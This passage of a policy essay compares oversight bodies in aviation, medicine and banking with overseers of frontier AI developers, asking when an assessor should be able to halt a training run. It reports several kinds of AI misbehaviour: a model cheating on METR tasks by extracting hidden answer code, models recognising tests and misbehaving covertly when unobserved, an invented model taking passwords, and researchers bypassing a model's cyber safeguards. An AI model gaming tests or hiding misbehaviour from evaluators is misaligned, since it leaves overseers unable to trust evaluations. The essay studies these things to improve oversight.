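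Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up similar bodies, with funding the company cannot withdraw and a clear line between binding decisions and advice. That line would be hard to copy at a frontier developer, where a single case can be a training run worth billions of dollars. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, which may be why it accepted binding decisions on single cases while keeping control of policy.

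### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, train collisions and other transport accidents. It can subpoena evidence, so it does not depend on an airline's cooperation to get it. It cannot regulate anyone, but it sends recommendations to regulators, companies and others. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer those addressed to the department within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal.

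For years, the NTSB has put its adoption rate at a little over 80%. It decides for itself whether a response is acceptable, and it can accept an alternative to what it asked for. It keeps a recommendation open while it waits for action, so a rate calculated only on closed recommendations leaves out the open ones, which probably include many of the most expensive. As with Meta's board, every recommendation counts equally, so a request to revise a manual counts as much as a request to refit every aircraft of a certain type.

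A high adoption rate can also hide long delays. After two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB began urging railroads to install controls that could automatically stop a train when its crew did not. Most took decades to do so. Congress required the technology in 2008, after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing it at the end of 2020. A count made then would include the advice as a success, but a delay of decades would be too long in the invented case, where the company has seven weeks of training left.

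### When advice works

Whether a developer follows outside advice seems to depend more on how much it would disrupt the developer's work than on anything about the adviser. OpenAI fixed flaws in its monitoring and handed over more transcripts because outsiders asked, and neither step was very disruptive. None of the cases above shows a developer stopping a training run because an outside evaluator recommended it. The pauses show that a developer will accept major disruption when its own agents' behavior alarms it, which is encouraging, but an evaluator's job is to find the danger before that happens.

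Publicity did little to bring about the monitoring repairs, which followed a report the public never saw in full. It appears to have helped more with the pledges Altman and Amodei made under public scrutiny, which their critics can now compare with the November agreements. Publicity works best when readers can check a company's conduct against a specific commitment. It is weak when the company may redact the evidence or never releases the model in question.

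Organizations that receive recommendations from the Oversight Board or the NTSB must respond to them, but OpenAI apparently has no such duty to its assessors. A duty to respond does not make anyone agree, but it creates a record of refusals, which is needed to calculate an adoption rate and to ask whether the company accepted only the easy advice. If a developer had to answer the 40 logs in writing, its engineers would also have to put on record their prediction that later training will remove the habit, and the assessor could check that prediction in the next checkpoint.

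Working with a developer repeatedly can give outside investigators more access, but it can also influence what they publish. OpenAI invited the Hugging Face investigators back twice and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts on the last visit, and it has worked with Apollo on several earlier studies. But Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stand by their conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about this, because airlines cannot choose who investigates their crashes.

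That independence comes from the law, and so does much of the force of the NTSB's advice, because regulators and Congress can turn a recommendation into an order. Frontier developers already face some legal pressure of this kind. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, notes that state attorneys general obtained commitments from the company covering safety decisions like the ones it made in July, such as how to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume after a partial repair. California's lawsuit shows that an attorney general is willing to go to court. If a finding reached such an official, its effect would no longer depend on the company's willingness to listen, though the railroads' history suggests that it could still take a disaster to get anyone's attention.

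## Whether outsiders can judge well enough to overrule a developer

An order to stop matters only when the company would otherwise have carried on. If the engineers in the invented case agreed that later training would not remove the password habit, the assessor could probably halt the run just by asking. She needs power when they disagree, and whether using it helps depends on how often she is right in those disagreements and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

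An outside overseer with the power to halt a training run can make two mistakes. She can halt a run that would have turned out harmless, which wastes expensive computing time and delays a useful model. She can also let a harmful run continue because her tests missed a real danger. A more sensitive test usually misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms.

### When an order beats advice

The comparison between an order and advice depends on seven quantities:

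- p is the chance that a run is dangerous.
- s is the detection rate, the share of dangerous runs on which the assessor raises an alarm.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of safe runs on which she raises one anyway.
- H is the harm that a dangerous run does if it continues.
- C is the cost of stopping a run.
- a and b are the shares of true and false alarms that the company would heed if she could only advise.

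Suppose that a binding alarm always stops the run and that stopping it prevents all of the harm. The order helps when the run is dangerous, the assessor notices, and the company would have ignored her. Each such case saves H and costs C, so the average gain is p·s·(1−a)·(H−C). The order does damage when the run is safe, she raises a false alarm, and the company would rightly have ignored it. The average loss is (1−p)·f·(1−b)·C. A binding stop is therefore better than advice when

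p·s·(1−a)·(H−C) > (1−p)·f·(1−b)·C

With invented numbers, let 2% of runs be dangerous, and let the assessor catch 60% of those and raise a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones. The company would heed 70% of her true alarms and 40% of her false ones. A stop costs 1 unit and a disaster costs 100. In 1,000 runs, the averages would be:

| | Dangerous runs | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 20 | 980 |
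| Runs with an alarm | 12 | 98 |
| Alarms the company would heed | 8.4 | 39.2 |
| Alarms that need an order | 3.6 | 58.8 |

The order prevents 3.6 more disasters, each a gain of 99 units after subtracting the loss from stopping the run. It also needlessly halts 58.8 more safe runs, at a loss of 1 unit each. The gain averages 0.356 units per run and the loss 0.059, so the order is much better even though only 12 of the 110 alarms, about 11%, are true.

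The order prevents 3.6 disasters but adds 62.4 stops, or about 17 for each disaster prevented. It therefore does more harm than good if a disaster is less than about 17 times as harmful as a stop.

A 2% chance of losing 100 units is an expected loss of 2 units, so with these numbers, halting every run without testing would be better than letting every run proceed. The assessor's skill matters more if a disaster would lose between 17 and 50 units. In that range, halting every run loses more than it saves, but halting only when she raises an alarm still saves more than it loses. The case for an order depends at least as much on how bad a disaster would be as on how good she is at spotting one.

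The power to stop runs could also make the overseer worse at detecting dangerous ones, for instance if engineers told her less. When she can only advise, she detects 60% of dangerous runs and the company heeds 70% of those alarms, so 42% of dangerous runs get stopped. If she can order a stop, she has to stop slightly more than 42% to make up for the extra false alarms. Advice would be better if the power cut her detection rate from 60% to below about 45%.

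The formula doesn't account for rivals, so H overstates the harm prevented if halting one company's run sends its customers to a less careful competitor. It also treats H and C as agreed amounts, but different people bear them and disagree about their size. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar disagreement over which companies to audit, since some people will tolerate many unnecessary audits to avoid missing a dangerous company and others won't. The formula also covers only a single decision, but an assessor on site may have to decide again every week.

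### Three readings of one model

The values of s and f are hard to estimate for a real evaluator. A good evaluator can fail to measure even a model's capabilities, which are easier to test than its intentions, as METR found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

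- Counting the cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It had measured an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, more successfully, giving an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes and a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

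Suppose a law had let an assessor block any model with a horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have exceeded that limit on every reading but the first, so whether it could be blocked would have depended on how the assessor chose to treat cheating. As an adviser, METR could reach a useful conclusion without choosing a reading. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

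In November, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure". In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this are closer to real research than automatically checked coding exercises, but people have to score them, which leaves more room for dispute.

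Outside tests may also make models look more capable than they are at ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear pass or fail and so leave out much of the messiness of real jobs. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. If he is right, an overseer who relied on benchmarks would raise too many false alarms about capability.

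### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently during the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked them which were which. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

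The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. Other experiments suggest that some do act on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. This suggests that ordinary tests can make a model look safer than it is.

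Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model might misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences. The tests in the OpenAI metagaming study described earlier erred in this direction. An assessor cannot just add a safety margin to her results, because she does not know whether they overstate or understate the risk.

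Even good behaviour becomes hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't settle whether a model has done so, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

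### Why alarms are easier to support than clearances

A clean result proves little about rare dangers, even if the model does not recognise the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model produces harmful output at some worrying rate or at half that rate. She runs 520 prompts, the size of a common benchmark, and sees no harm:

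- If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, the clean result shifts the odds towards the safer answer by a factor of about 14.
- If it is 1 in 1,000, the factor is only about 1.3.
- If it is 1 in 100,000, the result tells her almost nothing.

If harmful outputs occur at a rate below roughly 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without one would not shift the odds by a factor of two. Once the harm is rare enough, a single harmful output is better evidence than a set of prompts that produced none. For a set of 520 prompts, the two are equally informative at a rate of about 1 in 750.

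The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent and that the benchmark does not adapt to the model. Skilled testers who search for weaknesses can learn much more from each attempt. But Kaur warns against judging testers by how often they succeed, because an attack that works on safe and dangerous models alike doesn't help a tester tell which kind she is testing.

Experts who met to set priorities for safety research reached a compatible view. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) changed the description of the science from "nascent" to "not fully mature", but added that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst cases.

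This is a stronger case for letting overseers stop a run than for letting them certify one as safe. Forty logs of a model taking passwords are fairly good evidence that something is wrong, even if nobody can say how dangerous it is, but a thousand clean logs would be poor evidence that the model could never cause a catastrophe.

### Whether developers judge better

A developer has experience with its earlier models. It can also study unreleased models and has records of how its own staff use them. Developers themselves create some of the gap between what they know and what outsiders know. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

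But developers have to use many of the same imperfect tests. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, mentioned earlier, can be roughly compared with the company's own. METR found that they were improving nearly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. After about eleven weeks at the company, it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. METR explained that its estimate was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. With access to the company's data, the outsiders reached an estimate close to the company's.

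Anthropic's employees gave less reliable estimates when asked informally. In Slack polls, some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these figures as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's speedup does not measure the whole company's. METR had made mistakes too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

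People who agree on the measurements could still disagree about what to do. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and the policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Someone with the authority to enforce it would have to decide what counts as dramatic, and more data might not help.

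The developer probably knows its model better than the assessor does, but in the worked example that is not enough to make advice better than an order. With the other numbers unchanged, advice is better only if the company acts on more than about 95% of true alarms. If the loss from a disaster is 30 units instead of 100, the threshold is still about 83%. To act on a true alarm, the company has to recognise that it is true and be willing to bear the losses from stopping, and the cases in the previous section give little reason to expect this.

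### What clinical trials do about false stops

Medical researchers have dealt with both kinds of mistake for much longer. In many large drug trials, an independent data monitoring board examines the results as they come in, while the doctors and the sponsoring company do not know which patients are getting the drug. The board can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is hurting people, if it clearly works, or if the trial is unlikely to give an answer, but the sponsor formally makes the decision. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can order a clinical hold, which stops a trial whether or not the sponsor agrees.

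The trial's plan normally sets in advance when the board will look at the results and how strong the evidence must be for it to recommend stopping. Without such a plan, repeated looks would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a drug has no effect and a single test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. If statisticians run the test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%.

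One remedy is to set a stricter limit at every look. With five looks, a limit of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Another common method, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, starts with a very strict limit and relaxes it over time. At the first of five looks, the result must be one that chance would produce only about once in 200,000 trials, while the limit at the last look is about 4%.

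An assessor who checks a training run every week has the same problem. Suppose the 2% trigger described earlier is applied to samples of 1,000 logs, and the true rate is a steady 1.5%, which the company and the officials have agreed to tolerate. A single sample would exceed 2% about 8% of the time. With a fresh sample in each of the remaining seven weeks, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause is more than 40%. Raising the limit for weekly checks or requiring two bad samples in a row would reduce that chance, but would also make it easier to miss a real problem. Trial boards often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, which makes sense for AI too if a disaster would be much worse than a delay.

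A trial has a comparison group, and the board counts injuries that have already happened to patients, whereas a training run has no comparison group and the harms that matter most have not happened yet. The drug also does not change in response to the limit. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, compares AI testing with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. A developer could deliberately make a model behave differently during tests, but a model could also learn to do so without anyone asking.

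A binding limit gives the company more reason than advice does to train towards the test, so the test could lose its value sooner. Gasser and colleagues want several evaluators with different incentives, and a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework so that it lapses unless someone shows it still works. *The Law of Evaluation* (2026), by Ho, Martin and Tagal, also calls for evaluation to continue after a system is in use, with pilots and randomized trials where possible, because short tests reveal little about what happens later.

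### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government overruled a developer in June 2026, when none of these rules were in place. On 9 June, Anthropic had released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

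*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports differing accounts of the hours before the order. Officials said they had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Another source said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

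To justify the order, the department cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department previously did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that a user who sends a prompt and gets a reply has received the model's technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

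Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

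The government gives a different reason for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, was responsible for such assessments. He also confirmed that there had been no review across government departments, and said the law did not require one. Four members of Congress from both parties had already written to the Commerce Secretary to request the technical evaluations behind the order and to ask whether the department had held other models to the same standard (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

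The controls lasted 18 days, and businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products lost it overnight. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned them to check for tools that might still be calling the model automatically. On 26 June, the government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards.

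On the public evidence, the order looks more like a false alarm than a disaster averted. A bypass is weak evidence that a model is unusually dangerous if it only gets the model to do what weaker, unrestricted models already do. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see what justified the order, though a secret assessment might. The intervention had some benefits, including the new filter, but a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself.

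The case provides little evidence about how well independent evaluators would use a power to stop. Officials acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon, and nobody had published a standard for when a bypass was serious enough to act on. The government's letter of 30 June did not set one either. Spencer Fane notes that the government reserves the right in the letter to bring the controls back, but sets no criteria for doing so and promises no hearing or appeal.

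Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure. Officials could use such a scale to set a threshold before the next release, but some of the companies writing it develop models that the threshold would restrict.

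## Whether overseers use the power they have, and what it does to their access

The Commerce Department acted against Claude Fable 5 within about a day, on public evidence that looks weak. Other overseers with strong powers have let a known problem grow for months. Supporters of the advisory role can therefore argue that the assessor in the invented case would gain little from the power to halt the run, because engineers would tell her less and she might not dare to use that power.

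### What staff tell someone who can stop them

If an assessor could halt his colleagues' run, an engineer could keep the password problem from her without lying. He could answer only the question she asked and not mention the problem, which she didn't know enough to ask about.

Legal power does, however, increase access to documents. A volunteer reviewer sees only what the company agrees to show her, while an official with legal power can demand the monitoring records and the messages in which the team first discussed the passwords. The company also cannot remove the official for writing something unflattering. But people who expect an official to read their messages may put less in writing.

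The balance depends on where her findings come from. In the earlier worked example, an adviser detected 60% of dangerous runs, and the power to stop runs did more harm than good only if it cut her detection rate below about 45%. Suppose that remarks from staff account for 20 of those 60 percentage points and records for the other 40. She would have to lose three-quarters of what she learns from staff to fall to that threshold. If legal power helped her find another 5 points in the records, she could lose all of the remarks and still be at the threshold. This treats remarks and records as separate, though, and she often learns from an engineer's remark which of a million logs to open.

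### Evidence from banks, a reactor and pilots

Bank examination provides some evidence that strict oversight leads to more accurate reporting. In *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, Costello, Granja and Weber (2019) measured how strictly different regulators enforced the rules on capital, a bank's cushion against losses, and how often regulators made banks correct their financial reports. The study covered American commercial banks from 2001 through 2010 and focused on errors that inflated capital, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?* Strict regulators were more likely to force corrections, especially before downturns and at banks with riskier assets.

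The corrections that regulators forced don't show that bankers were frank with them. Bankers might have hidden more from strict regulators, who still found more. All the regulators in the study had legal power, so it compares overseers who used their power differently, not overseers with and without it.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a better example of concealment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant and can order a plant to shut down. In late 2001, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse early for an inspection, but the commission let it run until February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The operator later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the commission. As the argument about candour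 would lead us to expect, it had misled the regulator when telling the truth could have led to the plant's closure. But an adviser would have had to rely even more on what the operator said.

Aviation regulators have tried to get candid reports from pilots without giving up the power to punish them. In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handed the job of collecting pilots' confidential safety reports to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The arrangement shows that the FAA expected pilots to say more to someone without power over them, but not how much more they say.

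This evidence doesn't show how much an engineer at a frontier developer would hold back from an overseer. A good test would compare what the same staff tell an overseer before and after she gains power over them. It would also have to separate fear of the overseer from fear of the employer, which the OpenAI dismissals may have increased.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises banks in roughly the way Wills wants officials to supervise AI developers. It supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups. The bank had large losses on its bonds and other securities, and many of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They did, and California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March 2023.

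Supervisors had found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve counted 31 supervisory findings still open when the bank failed, out of 54 issued since 2019. Other banks had around 10, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Twelve of the 31 were "matters requiring immediate attention", the more urgent kind. About a dozen concerned computer systems and data security, and six concerned liquidity (the bank's ability to pay customers cash on demand), but only one concerned interest rate risk.

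The supervisors were slow to go beyond findings. In November 2021, a new team told the bank that its liquidity risk management was below standard. The team considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but it and other officials decided they did not yet have enough support, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. They issued the lower rating in August 2022.

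A rating that low creates a presumption that supervisors will take an informal enforcement action, in this case a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed nearly seven months later. Several offices had to work on it, and they had also considered waiting for the results of upcoming examinations. In December 2022, the supervisory team warned senior officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. Clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year.

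The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough, but the reason is disputed. Staff interviewed for the review said they were under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. In 2021, supervisors told the bank to expect a memorandum about information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

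A newer review, by the consulting firm Starling, puts less blame on politics. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports the review's preliminary finding that some staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain they were right. Starling found that neither the regulatory changes of 2018 nor any directive from Randal Quarles, who ran supervision until October 2021, had caused the delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history". Senators wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Starling appeared to have deep connections to Quarles.

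Both reviews describe staff who wanted more certainty before they acted. They disagree about whether political appointees had taught them to want it.

Starling's second interim report adds that responsibility and authority were split between the Federal Reserve's board in Washington and its regional banks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). Three of the four people who had held or filled the top supervisory job described its authority in executive terms, and the fourth described it as shared across a federation. Disagreement at the top about who can give an order may help explain why an examiner hesitates to ask for one.

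*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervisors often use their power effectively. A list of famous failures would not refute that, because nobody holds an inquiry when an examiner quietly gets a bank to fix a problem. For the same reason, the Silicon Valley Bank case cannot show how often supervisors fail to use their power.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft maker cannot sell a new model to American airlines until the FAA certifies it, so the agency has a veto. But the FAA authorises some Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, the checks covered new flight control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to both of the crashes mentioned earlier.

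The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It could hardly have refused approval over a danger it did not understand. The arrangement also did not ensure that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf were independent enough, and the FAA's own engineers struggled to balance certifying Boeing's aircraft with overseeing the company.

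The FAA had the legal right to look more closely, so a power to compel disclosure would not have fixed this by itself. An overseer also needs staff who know what to ask for and have time to read the answer. A government agency that accepted a developer's own summary of its safety tests would be in much the same position, no matter how strong its power to block a release.

The FAA knew more after the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, and still let the aircraft fly. It grounded the plane in March 2019, after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. HSToday reports that the inspector general found the agency's steps after the accidents consistent with its overall process for assessing risk. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. An official considering such an expensive order after one crash, with the cause still under investigation, has a strong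 incentive to wait.

### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board was an internal body, but it had more formal power over the company than almost anyone proposes to give an outside overseer. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recounts that the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 because he was "not consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Within days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

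If the directors were right about Altman, their power to fire him had not made him candid. This suggests that an overseer can hold the strongest sanction and still feel badly informed, though it doesn't show that the power made Altman less candid. Caputo identifies a similar weakness in OpenAI's later arrangements. The board learned about dangerous models from an internal safety team and an advisory group, and the chief executive controlled who served on both. Caputo wants the board to ratify appointments to these groups, their members to be harder to dismiss, and their funding not to depend on the company's growth.

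The board's decision was legally valid, but the directors needed employees and investors to go along with it, and many of those people had a lot to lose. An outside regulator would depend less on their cooperation. If a law barred the company from continuing a training run, the engineers could resign in protest, but the run would still be illegal. If the law covered every frontier developer, they could not restart it at a rival either. Employees and investors could still put pressure on the politicians who appoint the regulator.

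### Pressure on the overseer

The Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA worked for the company and its regulator at the same time. Elsewhere, overseers more often move from one to the other. An assessor who hopes for a job at the company may go easy on it, although she could also try to impress it by being rigorous. In its account of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve does not blame supervisors' hopes of working at the bank. The bank had a different close tie to the Federal Reserve, because its chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Reserve Bank until the day his bank failed, though directors there have no role in supervision.

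Frontier AI may be more exposed to this problem than banking. Few people are skilled at reading a half-trained model's logs, and the developers are the companies that most want to hire them. A long waiting period before an assessor could take such a job would make her more independent, but it could also discourage good people from becoming assessors.

Politicians can weaken an overseer without changing its legal powers. In 2025, Michelle Bowman, who now runs supervision at the Federal Reserve, moved to cut its regulatory staff by about 30%. Her predecessor, Michael Barr, warned that the cuts would limit findings and enforcement (The Independent, *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight*, 2025). According to the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren and other senators have asked about reports that Bowman may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained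 to her. If examiners believe those reports, true or not, they have another reason to wait until they are certain before acting.

### Why smaller powers get more use

The belief that it is safer not to act can be put in numbers. Let q be the assessor's estimate of the chance that a run is dangerous, b what she personally gains by acting when it is, and c what she loses by acting when it is not. She has a personal reason to act only if q·b is greater than (1−q)·c, which means that

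q > c / (b + c)

Suppose that being right is worth 1 unit to an assessor, while a mistaken halt would lose her 9 units in reputation. She would halt the run only if she were more than 90% sure it was dangerous. If a mistaken order for two days of extra tests would lose her only a quarter of a unit, she would order them whenever she put the danger above 20%. If she read the 40 logs and put the danger at 30%, she would order the tests but not the halt.

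The overseer's threshold for a halt is far from the one that would be best for everyone. In the earlier example, a disaster does 100 units of harm and a halt does 1, so a halt that prevents the disaster is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. Protecting her from punishment for honest mistakes would narrow the gap, as would requiring her to explain in writing why she did not act.

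Bank regulators already need stronger evidence to take stronger measures. Under a rule that two American agencies finalised in August 2026, an examiner can make an observation that the bank is free to ignore (National Law Review, *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision*, 2026). To demand a correction, the examiner generally has to show that a practice could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. The agency can call the practice unsafe and take enforcement action only if the harm is likely or has already happened.

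The same rule directs examiners away from faults in procedures and paperwork. This might have helped focus attention at Silicon Valley Bank, where far more findings concerned computer systems than interest rates. But three of the most important warnings, in May 2022, were about the bank's board, risk management and internal audit, and an examiner might have found it hard to tie those to a specific loss in advance. Overseers of AI developers face the same difficulty, because a gap in a company's monitoring looks like a procedural fault until an AI agent exploits it.

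Overseers can also use small powers as a substitute for large ones. The Federal Reserve issued 54 findings to Silicon Valley Bank and never finished the memorandum. One remedy is to set a deadline for each step and make the next step automatic. In the invented case, the company might have three days to explain the 40 logs and a week to run tests that the assessor chooses. If the habit remained, the run would pause for 14 days unless a senior official signed a decision to let it continue. Officials had to agree before anything happened in the bank's case, but here a delay would leave the run paused, so a cautious official could no longer avoid responsibility by waiting.

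### The rule against reviewing one's own work

Financial auditors face a similar question about how far a reviewer can go. When the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor had been earning more from it for consulting and other services than for the audit. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from keeping a listed client's books, designing its financial systems or valuing its assets. Auditors who did any of this would later have to judge their own work. The rules also forbid auditors to act as the client's management, even if they design nothing.

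Design advice to a developer clearly breaks the rule against self-review. A veto is different, and auditors already have something close to one. A listed company must publish audited accounts, and the auditor can refuse to give them a clean opinion until the company corrects them. She is not writing the accounts when she refuses, because she compares them with published accounting standards and the company decides how to fix them. An assessor who could stop a run only when it failed a standard set in advance would be in a similar position. If she could stop it whenever she thought the danger outweighed the benefits, she would still not be reviewing her own design, but her role would be much closer to management.

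Even a yes-or-no decision creates a record that the overseer may want to defend. The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had not designed its investments, but reluctance to overturn a recent satisfactory rating helped delay the bank's downgrade. A new team had taken over by then, so replacing the assessor after each decision might not be enough if her successor works for the same organization. Someone from a different organization could make the next decision, but would start with less knowledge of the model.

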